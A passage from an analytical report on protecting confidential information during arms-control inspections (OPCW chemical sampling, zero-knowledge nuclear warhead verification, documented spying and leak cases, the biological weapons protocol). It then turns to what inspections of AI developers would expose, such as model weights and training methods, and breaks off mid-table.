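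Both sides can check the instrument. Before analysing the samples, inspectors inject a mixture of known compounds to show that the instrument can detect them, and then plain solvent to show that it is clean. They inject the mixture again at the end of the day. Company staff and government escorts may watch throughout. If everyone agrees, the plant can use its own instrument with AMDIS installed, so that the raw data never enter the inspectors' equipment.

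Leaving out quantities protects a recipe but can make findings harder to explain. The OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008) covers the first 13 industry inspections in a sampling trial. Inspectors several times found low levels of impurities that matched the database, and they could explain them only because they knew the plant's process chemistry. Without a figure for the amount, an inspector has to learn more about the process to tell a harmless by-product from deliberate production. The OPCW therefore began working on a way to make rough estimates of quantities.

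### Chemicals missing from the database

A blinded instrument cannot identify a chemical that is not in its database. At one of the 13 inspections, the database had no analytical data on three of the four scheduled chemicals that the plant had declared. A blinded analysis would have failed to identify most of the chemicals that the inspectors had come to check, even though the company was hiding nothing.

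That kind of gap is easy to close by adding entries to the database. Tucker reported that it held about 2,000 chemicals in late 2006, and the OPCW's later *Sampling and Analysis* gives a figure of more than 5,000. Outside experts check each new entry before the Executive Council approves it, so governments have a say in which chemicals the inspectors' software can recognise.

Weapons that no schedule lists are harder to deal with, because a government planning to cheat has good reason to choose one. When Tucker wrote, the schedules did not include most of the novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists invented in the 1970s and 1980s. Member states added groups of them only in 2019. Some Western governments had worried that listing the agents would publish their molecular structure and help others make them. The OPCW's scientific advisers suggested in 2003 that the database include certain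 unscheduled chemicals, and Tucker noted that the OPCW could classify the sensitive spectra. The instrument could then identify an agent without the OPCW publishing its structure, but it would still miss an agent known only to the government that invented it.

Open mode avoids much of this problem, since chemists can at least see an unexpected compound and compare it with large commercial libraries. It can also protect an innocent company from a false accusation, because a wider library may contain a better match for a harmless product that resembles a scheduled chemical. The OPCW made this argument to its hosts, and 11 of the first 13 inspections used open mode. None of the 13 found any undeclared scheduled chemicals.

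Most of those governments evidently decided that open mode was safe enough. But the OPCW had prepared the trial carefully, and most of the host countries had visited its laboratory beforehand. Some companies elsewhere may also have more to lose. The OPCW still lists restricted analysis as a limit on what its chemists can find. Tucker proposed instead that inspectors use open mode but leave behind every sample and every part containing residue, and erase the computer's storage before they left. This would protect the company from a leaked file, though the inspectors would still remember what they had seen.

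The choice between blinded and open mode depends on what inspectors need to find out. A blinded analysis gives them most of the information they need on a routine visit to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but it could be useless in a challenge inspection over a suspected new type of weapon. Ralf Trapp, a chemical weapons expert whom Tucker consulted, said that in that case inspectors could insist on open mode and report a refusal as an obstacle to their work.

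### The American ban on exporting samples

When analysis at the plant is inconclusive, the CWC lets inspectors send parts of the sample to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories. To prepare for this, inspectors divide each sample into eight parts. In the United States, two are for analysis on site, four are reserved for outside laboratories, one is kept by the host government, and one stays in joint custody.

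American law bars those four parts from leaving the country. The Senate made this a condition of ratifying the CWC in 1997, and Congress repeated it in the implementing law, *22 U.S.C. § 6724*. The ban is broader than blinding because it applies whether or not a sample contains a trade secret.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (2003) describes the dispute over requiring samples to be analyzed in the United States. Supporters wanted to protect national security and companies' proprietary information. Critics said the requirement undermined confidence in the results and gave other countries an excuse to do the same. According to Tucker, India was among the countries that followed, writing a right to keep samples at home into their own laws.

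The supporters have a real concern, because a vial holds the whole mixture and outside laboratories generally analyze it with several techniques and no blinding software. These laboratories could learn much more than an inspector at the plant. The OPCW has procedures to track samples and protect the data, but a company would still have to trust people it had never met, in a country whose courts it might not be able to use.

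Those same features make outside analysis useful, because using several techniques makes results on traces more reliable, and matching results from different countries are harder to dismiss. The United States could meet the requirement for two laboratories domestically, since in 2006 it had an approved army laboratory in Maryland and another at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. But if another government had accused the United States of making chemical weapons, clean results from those two laboratories would have persuaded few people. A country that copied the ban without having two approved laboratories would rule out this form of analysis.

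The ban probably makes little difference to most routine inspections, where samples come straight from the process and contain plenty of whatever the plant is making. It does more damage in a serious dispute, when the evidence may be a trace on a wiped surface and the host government's claims are already in doubt. An exception for challenge inspections would prevent much of that damage and still protect ordinary companies.

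### A yes-or-no test for enriched uranium

Inspectors at a centrifuge plant want to know whether the gas in a pipe is highly enriched (at least 20 percent uranium-235). In 1988 von Baeckmann reported that work at the British enrichment plant had produced a "yes/no" technique for determining that the pipes contained no highly enriched uranium.

Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays that a detector outside the pipe can count, but the count depends on the amount of gas as well as its enrichment. Gas enriched to 40 percent gives the same count as gas enriched to 4 percent that is ten times as dense. Uranium stuck to the inside of the pipe adds to the count. To work out the enrichment, inspectors need to know how much of the count comes from the gas and how dense that gas is.

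Inspectors looking for highly enriched uranium don't need the exact enrichment or density of the gas in a pipe, because 4 percent and 5 percent enrichment are equally acceptable. A yes-or-no answer can withhold both figures. The enrichment could show what the operator was making for a customer or how it had arranged its cascades, and the density would help an engineer work out how the centrifuges were running.

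Such a test would not catch a plant that secretly made extra low-enriched uranium, since the answer would correctly be no. It also covers only the pipe and the moment that the inspectors choose.

### Information barriers and the problem of trust

Arms control specialists use the term "information barrier" for equipment that measures something sensitive but shows the inspector only an agreed result. They developed the idea furthest for nuclear warheads. Treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could count by their missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty covering warheads in storage, or on their way to be dismantled, would need a way to tell a real warhead from a decoy. Detailed radiation measurements could do that, but they would also reveal the weapon's design to foreign inspectors.

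Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), distinguish two kinds of test. An attribute test checks a few agreed properties. The Trilateral Initiative, run by the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002, checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass and whether its mix of isotopes was within set limits. The equipment could show a green light if the object passed. But once the two sides have agreed on the limits, the host knows exactly what a fake needs to contain. A template test is harder to fool because it compares the whole object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

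Both kinds of test create two problems of trust:

- **Authentication.** The inspector has to know that the device is honest. The host could have altered it to show a green light for any object.
- **Certification.** The host has to know that the device leaks nothing. It could contain a hidden memory or transmitter that gives the inspector the full measurement.

Making the device easier for inspectors to trust tends to make the host's secrets harder to protect, and vice versa. Inspectors would gain confidence if they could take the device apart after the test, but by then it might hold the secret data. If the host keeps the device to protect the data, it has time to tamper with it. Computers make this harder, because both sides would have to check complex chips and code for a very small change. In Scientific American's *Put Up Your Nukes*, Glaser says that relying on a computer makes it easier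 for the host to fake the process and for others to snoop on it.

Choosing devices at random helps the inspector detect tampering. If the host supplies ten identical devices, the inspector can pick one at random for the test and take the other nine home to examine. If the host has altered one device, there is only a 10 percent chance that the inspector will use it in the test, and a 90 percent chance that the inspector will take it apart. If the host has altered all ten, the inspector is certain to discover the tampering, provided that the inspector can recognise the alteration.

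The inspector must also know that nobody has swapped the device since it was chosen. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) proposes a detector with an internal structure too irregular to copy. The inspector first records how the detector responds to a laser from many positions and angles. Later, the inspector picks some of these positions and angles at random, and the host repeats the measurements. Any change in the detector should alter the response.

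### A warhead test that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid collecting the secret data at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A later section covers the use of these proofs for AI.

A 2012 paper uses marbles to illustrate how an inspection can answer only one question. A host has two bags and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. The inspector opens nine pairs to check this. The host then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and the inspector counts the marbles in both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but the inspector cannot work out how many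 marbles came from either bag.

*A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014) describes a design that uses neutrons. A source fires them at the warhead, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the weapon. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the "negative" of that picture. A genuine warhead then brings every detector up to the same total, which is the count a detector would record with nothing in the way.

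With invented round numbers, three detectors might read as follows:

| Detector | Loaded beforehand | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| B | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| C | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals and can't work out from three readings of 1,000 where the warhead is dense. The reading of 1,150 at detector A is enough to identify the fake.

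Real counts vary by chance. With an average of 1,000, the standard deviation (the typical spread) is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. A reading of 1,150 is therefore nearly five standard deviations too high. But a better fake that let through 320 neutrons at detector A would give a reading of about 1,020, which could easily happen by chance. Counting 100 times as many neutrons would make the fake obvious, because the difference would grow from 20 to 2,000 while the standard deviation would grow only to about 316.

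The spread of the readings must not reveal the secret either. If the host loaded detector A with exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, and an inspector who saw many readings could work out the 300 from their spread. The host therefore loads the detectors by exposing them to neutrons, so that the first 700 also vary at random. The variances add to 700 + 300 = 1,000, the same as for a detector with no warhead in front of it.

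A dishonest host could still load a detector to suit the fake. If detector A started with 550 counts, the fake's 450 would bring the total to 1,000. To prevent this, the host has to prepare one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another for the object under test, and the inspector decides at the last minute which set goes with which. If the host has loaded one set for a real warhead and the other for a fake, the inspector has a 50 percent chance of swapping them. Detector A would then show 850 for the reference and 1,150 for the fake. Over five rounds with new detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection every time falls to 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. In a presentation of the method, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 percent.

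Testing more objects together changes the odds. If a host presents one genuine reference and *n* − 1 fakes, each with a matching set of detectors, its best chance of getting through one round is:

*chance of escape = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × b*

Here *b* is the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. With ten objects and *b* at 10 percent, the host would escape detection 19 percent of the time (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*). More rounds would reduce that percentage.

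### Where the warhead test could fail

A panel convened at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the 2014 design. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, valued the inspector's last-minute choice but found that the test shows only that objects are alike, so a set of empty containers would pass. Inspectors therefore need a reference object they know is a real warhead, and they must guard it from then on. They could pick one at random from a deployed missile, on the assumption that a state would not fill its missiles with decoys, but the panel thought a suspicious treaty partner might doubt that assumption.

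The method also protects the secret only when the test succeeds. If the neutron source failed to switch on, detector A would read 700, and the inspector could subtract that from 1,000 to find the missing 300. A warhead placed slightly out of line would leave a faint outline of its edges. Even errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. This deters cheating, since a host who presents a fake risks revealing the design of the real weapon, but an accident could also reveal an honest host's design.

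The panel suggested shuffling the detectors after the measurement and then counting each one separately. A single wrong count would still fail the object, but the inspector could not tell which position it came from. The panel was not sure this would hide everything, because the variation between counts might still reveal information.

The panel also noted that a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, and that person cannot use the record to convince anyone else. But under a treaty, both the host and the inspector may want to show other countries that the test was genuine and that they did not fake it together.

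### What the physical experiments showed

Philippe and colleagues built a small version of the test, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood in place of a warhead. Their seven detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so the detectors had no electronics to tamper with. They loaded the detectors with the negative of the original arrangement, exposed them to the object under test and counted the bubbles in photographs. They added up ten runs to reach about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

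When the cubes matched the original, the totals varied around the expected number as chance would predict and showed no sign of the pattern. The researchers then tried four fakes. The test clearly detected the three in which they had swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. The result was much less clear for the fourth, in which they replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one. A matching object would produce a difference that large about 1.3 percent of the time, so an inspector who allowed a 1 percent rate of false alarms would have accepted the fake.

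The experiment showed that the cancellation works with real neutrons and detectors. But it used only one neutron energy and one viewing direction, and it involved no plutonium or uranium. Nobody played the role of a host trying to defeat the test.

Fast neutrons like those in this experiment also distinguish poorly between isotopes. A state could exploit this by replacing weapons-grade plutonium, which is more than 90 percent plutonium-239, with plutonium from power reactors, which is about 60 percent. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) therefore used much slower neutrons in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. Each isotope absorbs slow neutrons at particular energies, leaving gaps in the spectrum that show which isotopes the object contains.

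To hide an object's composition, the host puts a filter of secret make-up in the beam. The inspector sees only the combined effect of object and filter, first for the reference object and then for the object under test. If the filter stays the same and the results differ, the objects must differ. The host supplies a new filter for each viewing angle so that the inspector cannot work out the shape by comparing angles.

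Engel and Danagoulian used molybdenum and tungsten in place of the two main plutonium isotopes. Their reference was a cylinder with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 of tungsten. The test took about five minutes per object and rejected cylinders with the wrong proportions. A box with the same thickness of each metal as the reference looked identical from the front, but turning it by 45 or 90 degrees revealed the difference. A genuine copy passed at all three angles.

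This test would be more intrusive on a real weapon. The explosive around the plutonium could weaken the neutron beam by a factor of about 1,000, so the host would first have to remove the plutonium core under joint supervision. The researchers also left for future work a proof that no other combination of materials could imitate plutonium or uranium. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the best way to verify a warhead without revealing its design as unsettled.

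## What the record shows about spying, leaks and business losses

People often use "spying" for three harms that can come from an inspection. An inspector can steal a company's secrets for a competitor, a government can use the visit to gather intelligence about another government, or someone can publish confidential papers. American intelligence agencies used UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence in the 1990s, and confidential OPCW papers have reached the public. No case of an inspector passing a company's trade secrets to a competitor appears to have become public, although West German and Japanese companies feared this in the 1960s.

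### Thousands of visits and no published theft

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). It carried out 241 inspections a year from 2016 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020, during the pandemic, and had recovered to 200 by 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Together, these figures give at least 4,680 industry inspections by the end of 2024.

None of them seems to have led to a formal dispute over secrets. The Confidentiality Commission, which hears such disputes, received no cases between its creation in 1997 and May 2016 (OPCW, 2016). In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) still spoke of what its members would do "if called upon", and they spent part of that meeting on a mock case.

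The OPCW counted 10 mistakes in handling confidential information in 2024, all made by member governments. The number fell from 25 after the OPCW trained their officials at regional meetings. Its report gives no details of what the mistakes exposed.

This record would be strong evidence only if thefts were usually discovered and made public. A company may never learn why a competitor's process improved. If it suspects an inspector, it may hide the loss from customers and shareholders instead of asking its government to complain. Even an official investigation may stay confidential.

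A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If inspectors committed *N* thefts, and each had a chance *d* of becoming public, then:

*chance that no theft became public = (1 − d)^N*

| Chance that each theft becomes public | No public case after 10 thefts | No public case after 50 thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost zero |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |

Fifty thefts would mean about one for every 94 OPCW industry inspections. The clean record makes theft on that scale unlikely unless nearly every case stays secret, but it is very weak evidence of whether there have been five or ten.

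Known thefts of enrichment technology also suggest that inspectors are not the main danger. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. Karl-Heinz Schaab, accused over the blueprints sold to Iraq, also worked in the industry. Such employees spend years with the technology and can ask colleagues to explain it, while an inspector spends a few days at a plant with an escort. A competitor that wants a secret process will therefore usually do better to recruit an engineer than an inspector.

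### What American companies expected

American companies worried about inspectors before the Senate approved the CWC in April 1997. That year the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro told its clients in an advisory, preserved on FindLaw as *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, that companies were most troubled by the loss of confidential business information and intrusive inspections by foreigners. Trade restrictions and the cost of compliance worried them less.

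Many of these companies had never dealt with arms control. The government estimated that about 100 American facilities handled enough second-schedule chemicals to have to report them, about 1,000 firms handled enough third-schedule chemicals, and about 3,000 manufacturers made other chemicals the treaty covered. The advisory warned makers of ballpoint pens and fertiliser that they might be among them. It told companies to mark their secrets as confidential, keep them apart from information relevant to the treaty, and train a guide for the inspectors. It also advised them not to let American environmental or workplace-safety officials join the visit, in case the officials used it to look for other violations.

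The lawyers thought that a company would struggle to recover its losses if an inspector stole from it. The Senate had already tried to deter theft by providing for the United States to withhold funding from the OPCW if the organization refused to waive the inspector's immunity. The United States then passed a law on compensation in 1998.

In practice, most plants see inspectors far less often than this degree of alarm might suggest. The OPCW's worldwide figures for 2024 give the following averages:

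| Type of plant | Sites subject to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-schedule chemicals | 229 | 42 | 5 years |
| Third-schedule chemicals | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The time between inspections varies from plant to plant, partly because the OPCW selects many plants at random. Inspectors rarely take samples, which can reveal more about a process than a tour of the plant. They took samples at only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, and at none in 2021 or 2022.

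Faulty declarations were the more common problem. After 108 of the 2024 inspections, the OPCW recommended that the state provide more information in its declarations. In three cases, inspectors found that a plant had been open to inspection only because of a declaration error, so its owner had risked trade secrets unnecessarily.

Companies were probably too pessimistic about theft, although the missing evidence makes this uncertain. Their fears may also have helped prevent theft, since the blinding software, the rules on copying papers and the American compensation law all addressed complaints like theirs. A later industry could not safely drop those protections just because nothing had gone wrong.

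Some of the largest companies also had a commercial reason to accept the risk. Under the treaty, member states would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after three years, so American exporters stood to lose business if the United States stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, supported ratification.

### American eavesdropping in Iraq

The best-documented abuse of inspections took place in Iraq, where they were used to gather military intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few permanent staff, so governments lent it experts and often continued to pay them. Some of these experts came from armed forces or intelligence agencies. Governments also supplied aerial photographs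 and tips, which UNSCOM needed because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment.

By 1996 UNSCOM's teams were also eavesdropping, carrying equipment to pick up the radio traffic of Iraqi guards who moved evidence before inspectors arrived. American, British and Israeli specialists helped them. UNSCOM's leaders could defend the eavesdropping as part of their job, since they were looking for weapons Iraq had promised to give up.

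In January 1999, American newspapers published the first accounts of spying through the inspections, and officials confirmed that American agents had worked on the teams. UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi sites and relays to send the pictures to Baghdad. That March, the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in this system and intercepted Iraqi military communications for about three years without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, became a prominent critic of Washington's use of UNSCOM.

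Searching for weapons was hard to separate from military spying because the same Iraqi security services hid weapons documents and protected Saddam Hussein. An intercepted message could help inspectors trace a lorry full of files or help a foreign air force locate the president's guards. Inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. The targets included those services' buildings. Whether or not information from inspections had informed the bombing, Iraq could now say that the inspectors had helped choose the targets.

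UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. Iraq had obstructed it for years and accused it of spying long before the newspaper reports, so the scandal alone did not cause the breakdown. But it made UNSCOM much harder to defend, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN rather than for the governments that had nominated them. Their head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade inspection findings for it. Inspectors did not get back into Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after they had left.

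Few of the confidentiality rules for chemical and nuclear inspections would have stopped the hidden antennas. Logs and locked cabinets protect papers that an inspectorate knows it has, but UNSCOM's leaders apparently did not know what their own equipment was collecting. Preventing such secret collection depends on who pays the inspectors, who builds the instruments and whether the host can check the instruments for hidden functions.

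### Iran accuses the IAEA

Iran has made similar accusations against the IAEA, with much weaker public evidence. In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, Iranian media published papers that they said Iran's intelligence service had taken from Israel. They claimed the papers showed IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi coordinating with Israeli officials. In July, Mahmoud Nabavian, an Iranian member of parliament, alleged that inspectors had carried spy chips in their shoes. Iranian officials also said a critical IAEA report and a vote by its Board had given Israel a pretext for the war.

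Grossi replied that the agency's report could not justify military action, which was a political decision. Outsiders could not authenticate the papers, and Nabavian produced no chip. The attack is also poor evidence of a leak from the agency, because Israel had its own sources, including a large archive of nuclear documents that its agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The IAEA had also described Iran's enrichment plants in detail in reports to the 35 governments on its Board. Such information can help an attacker even if every inspector follows the rules, so Iran's underlying worry is more reasonable than its specific allegations.

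Iran stopped cooperating with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in late June 2025 and removed surveillance cameras from its centrifuge halls, according to an article republished by Georgia Tech. Limited inspections later resumed elsewhere, but the IAEA has not returned to the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* that some nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In October, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

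The agency and Iran were no closer to agreement in November. The agency urged Iran to take gradual steps towards inspections, but Iran replied that the current security situation made even talks on resuming them impossible, according to News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026). At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

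In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also cited an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. The offer makes it more plausible that someone with access might sell what they know, but it does not show that any inspector has sold information.

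The accusations can damage verification even if they are false. If a host responds by removing cameras and seals, inspectors lose their continuous record of the material, and later visits may not reveal what happened in between. An accused inspectorate also has trouble clearing its name, because the rules that protect its hosts' secrets prevent it from publishing most of its information.

### Hackers at the OPCW

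The OPCW's best-known security incidents have involved governments and its own staff. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the organisation's headquarters in The Hague. The officers had equipment in the boot of their car for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The Netherlands expelled them, then made the case public that October.

The OPCW was then dealing with two matters that were awkward for Russia: the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and an alleged chlorine attack by Russia's ally Syria in the town of Douma. According to *Denying the Obvious*, an account of the disputes over chemical weapons in Syria, Russian agents had also been spying on the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland, which analysed samples for the OPCW. Russia secretly obtained the laboratory's report on the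 Skripal samples, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov quoted from it at a news conference.

Russia, a member state, had promised to protect such information. The OPCW can discipline an employee who breaks the rules but has no comparable power over a foreign minister.

Attacks on the OPCW have continued, and it reported a high volume of malicious software and fraudulent messages in 2024, some of them sophisticated and aimed at particular employees. It also spent part of that year strengthening the entrance to its headquarters, which protesters had invaded in December 2021, and estimated that it would need another €6 million to meet the UN's minimum standards for physical security. Because the inspectorate is such an attractive target, a chemical company has good reason to keep its flow diagrams at the plant even if it trusts every inspector.

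### The Douma papers

In May 2019 a website run by academics critical of Western accounts of the Syrian war published an internal OPCW paper on Douma by Ian Henderson, a staff member. According to *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019), Henderson suggested that somebody had placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand. The OPCW's official report had implied that they fell from the air, which would point to the Syrian government because the rebels had no aircraft.

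The OPCW investigated for about seven months. Odette Melono, its deputy director-general, led the work with help from two outside investigators (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*). They interviewed 29 people and examined e-mails and other electronic records. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) blames two former employees, whom it calls Inspector A and Inspector B.

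Inspector A, who wrote the leaked paper, had helped the Douma team measure and process the cylinders. After his team leader told him not to contact outsiders, he asked university professors to study the cylinders and misled them into thinking the OPCW had hired them. He gave them a memory stick that he said held only public material, but it contained documents and images in the OPCW's most sensitive class. He exchanged drafts with them through a personal e-mail account and showed his paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing highly sensitive information about the case with staff.

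The OPCW found that both men had committed serious breaches, but it could not establish who had sent the paper to the website. Neither man cooperated, and Inspector A would not name everyone who had received it. In this case, investigators had the document and knew its author and publication date. They would have much less evidence if a company suspected an inspector of revealing one of its operating temperatures.

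Supporters of the two men regarded them as whistle-blowers and believed the OPCW had used confidentiality to hide an honest disagreement about the evidence. A leaked letter and further internal papers followed later in 2019. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, publicly stood by the official report, according to infonews.ca's *Chemical watchdog chief expresses confidence in Douma report*. On the substance, the OPCW replied that both inspectors had missed most of the work. During the last seven months, the team had done most of its analysis, consulted three independent experts, examined many witness interviews and received the laboratory results. In 2023 another OPCW team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

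The OPCW's answer is persuasive about Douma, but the wider problem remains that senior officials investigated a leak that had embarrassed their own organisation, and outsiders could not see all the evidence on either side. The OPCW responded with more training, yearly declarations by staff that they understood their duties, and a comparison of its rules with those of six other organisations. These steps might prevent careless disclosure, but somebody who believes the inspectorate is suppressing the truth may leak anyway. A trusted way to record dissent would probably make that less likely.

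### The biological weapons protocol

Fear for trade secrets also helped stop an inspection system before it began. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would require states to declare certain laboratories and plants and receive visits. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001.

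American drug companies had opposed routine visits. Sampling poses a greater risk to them than to most chemical companies, because many medicines come from living cells that a company has spent years selecting and improving. A competitor could grow more cells from a few stolen ones and use them to make the product, whereas a stolen pesticide sample would only help it analyse the product. Even a wipe from a fermentation tank might pick up some cells. The tank's temperature and nutrients can also be valuable information, which companies often keep secret instead of patenting.

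The negotiators had written detailed rules to meet these concerns. Pearson and Sims (2000) examined the draft in *Article IV* a year and a half before the rejection and found the confidentiality provisions largely settled. The negotiators had borrowed heavily from the CWC and made the rules stricter in places. Staff would have to keep secrets indefinitely after leaving, rather than for the five years in the OPCW's secrecy agreements. The new organisation would keep its access records for ten years, and it could not handle confidential information until member states had approved its system for protecting that information. If a leak damaged a company, its government could take the case to a commission like the OPCW's.

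Most of these rules governed what inspectors did with information after they obtained it. Drug companies objected to letting inspectors obtain it at all, so better filing rules were unlikely to change their minds.

When the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced the rejection in Geneva, he said the protocol would put confidential business information at risk. He said it would also put national security at risk, because visits could expose American work on defences against biological attack. He argued it would do little to catch cheats, because a small weapons programme is easy to hide and can use the same equipment as a vaccine factory. American officials also worried that other countries would use the protocol to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment.

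The commercial argument depended partly on the doubts about detection. A small risk to a company's cells might be worth taking if visits were likely to find secret weapons work, but would look excessive if they would find almost nothing. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits could make cheating harder without being certain to catch it, and that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits before complaining that the text was weak.

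Commercial secrecy was probably not the deciding reason for the US rejection of the protocol. Mahley said that changing the draft could not make its approach work, whereas a government that only wanted better protection for drug companies would likely have sought changes. But the industry's opposition meant that the government faced little domestic pressure to keep negotiating. Chemical exporters had stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out of the CWC, but drug companies had no comparable reason to want the protocol. The talks collapsed after the rejection, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

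## What an AI inspection would expose

Model weights resemble a drug company's cells, because a stolen copy is enough to make the product. Unpublished training methods are more like a chemical company's recipes. An inspection would need to protect both, and a measure that protects the weights may do little to protect the methods.

### How developers build and run a model

Developers make a large model from data, algorithms and computing hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, divides the model's life into training, fine-tuning and inference.

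Training creates the model. For a language model, the developer's code runs huge amounts of text through thousands of specialised chips. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the code adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more likely. The code repeats this process trillions of times. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further to shape the model's behaviour, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Inference is the use of the model, in which chips compute an answer from a customer's request and the weights.

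### What a rival could gain

| Secret | What a rival gains from it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the system, without the cost of training it |
| Training code and methods | The ability to train better or cheaper models of its own |
| Training data | Material that was expensive to collect, and knowledge of which mixture works |
| Test results | An estimate of how far ahead the developer is, and where its safeguards fail |
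| Customer information | Customers' requests, which may contain business plans, personal details or state secrets |

The weights give a rival the most benefit for the least effort, but they are a large amount of data. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which is more than any inspector could memorise. An instrument that gave only yes-or-no answers would have to give 8 trillion of them to reveal the whole model.

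A method can be tiny by comparison. The secret might be as simple as showing the model short documents first and long ones last, which an inspector could remember after reading it once. Yes-or-no answers offer less protection here, because 20 of them can pick out one possibility among about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). An inspector who could choose the questions freely might work out an important training setting in a few minutes. To protect methods, the two sides would have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

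*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that such secrets can let a company train powerful models with fewer resources or give models new capabilities. It suggests their security is probably more neglected than that of model weights. At least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

A rival could test a stolen idea without a large laboratory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, a common data-centre chip. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones still work is expensive. A rival that learned which methods a competitor had kept would avoid much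 of that cost.

### What inspectors might have to check

A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Other treaties or licences might require safety tests before release, or ban certain training data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that inspectors would face much the same task under many such rules. They would have to establish that a developer's declarations are true and complete, and that the declared activities follow the rules.

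| Claim | Least information that would settle it |
|---|---|
| A training run stayed within a computing limit | Whether the total was below the limit |
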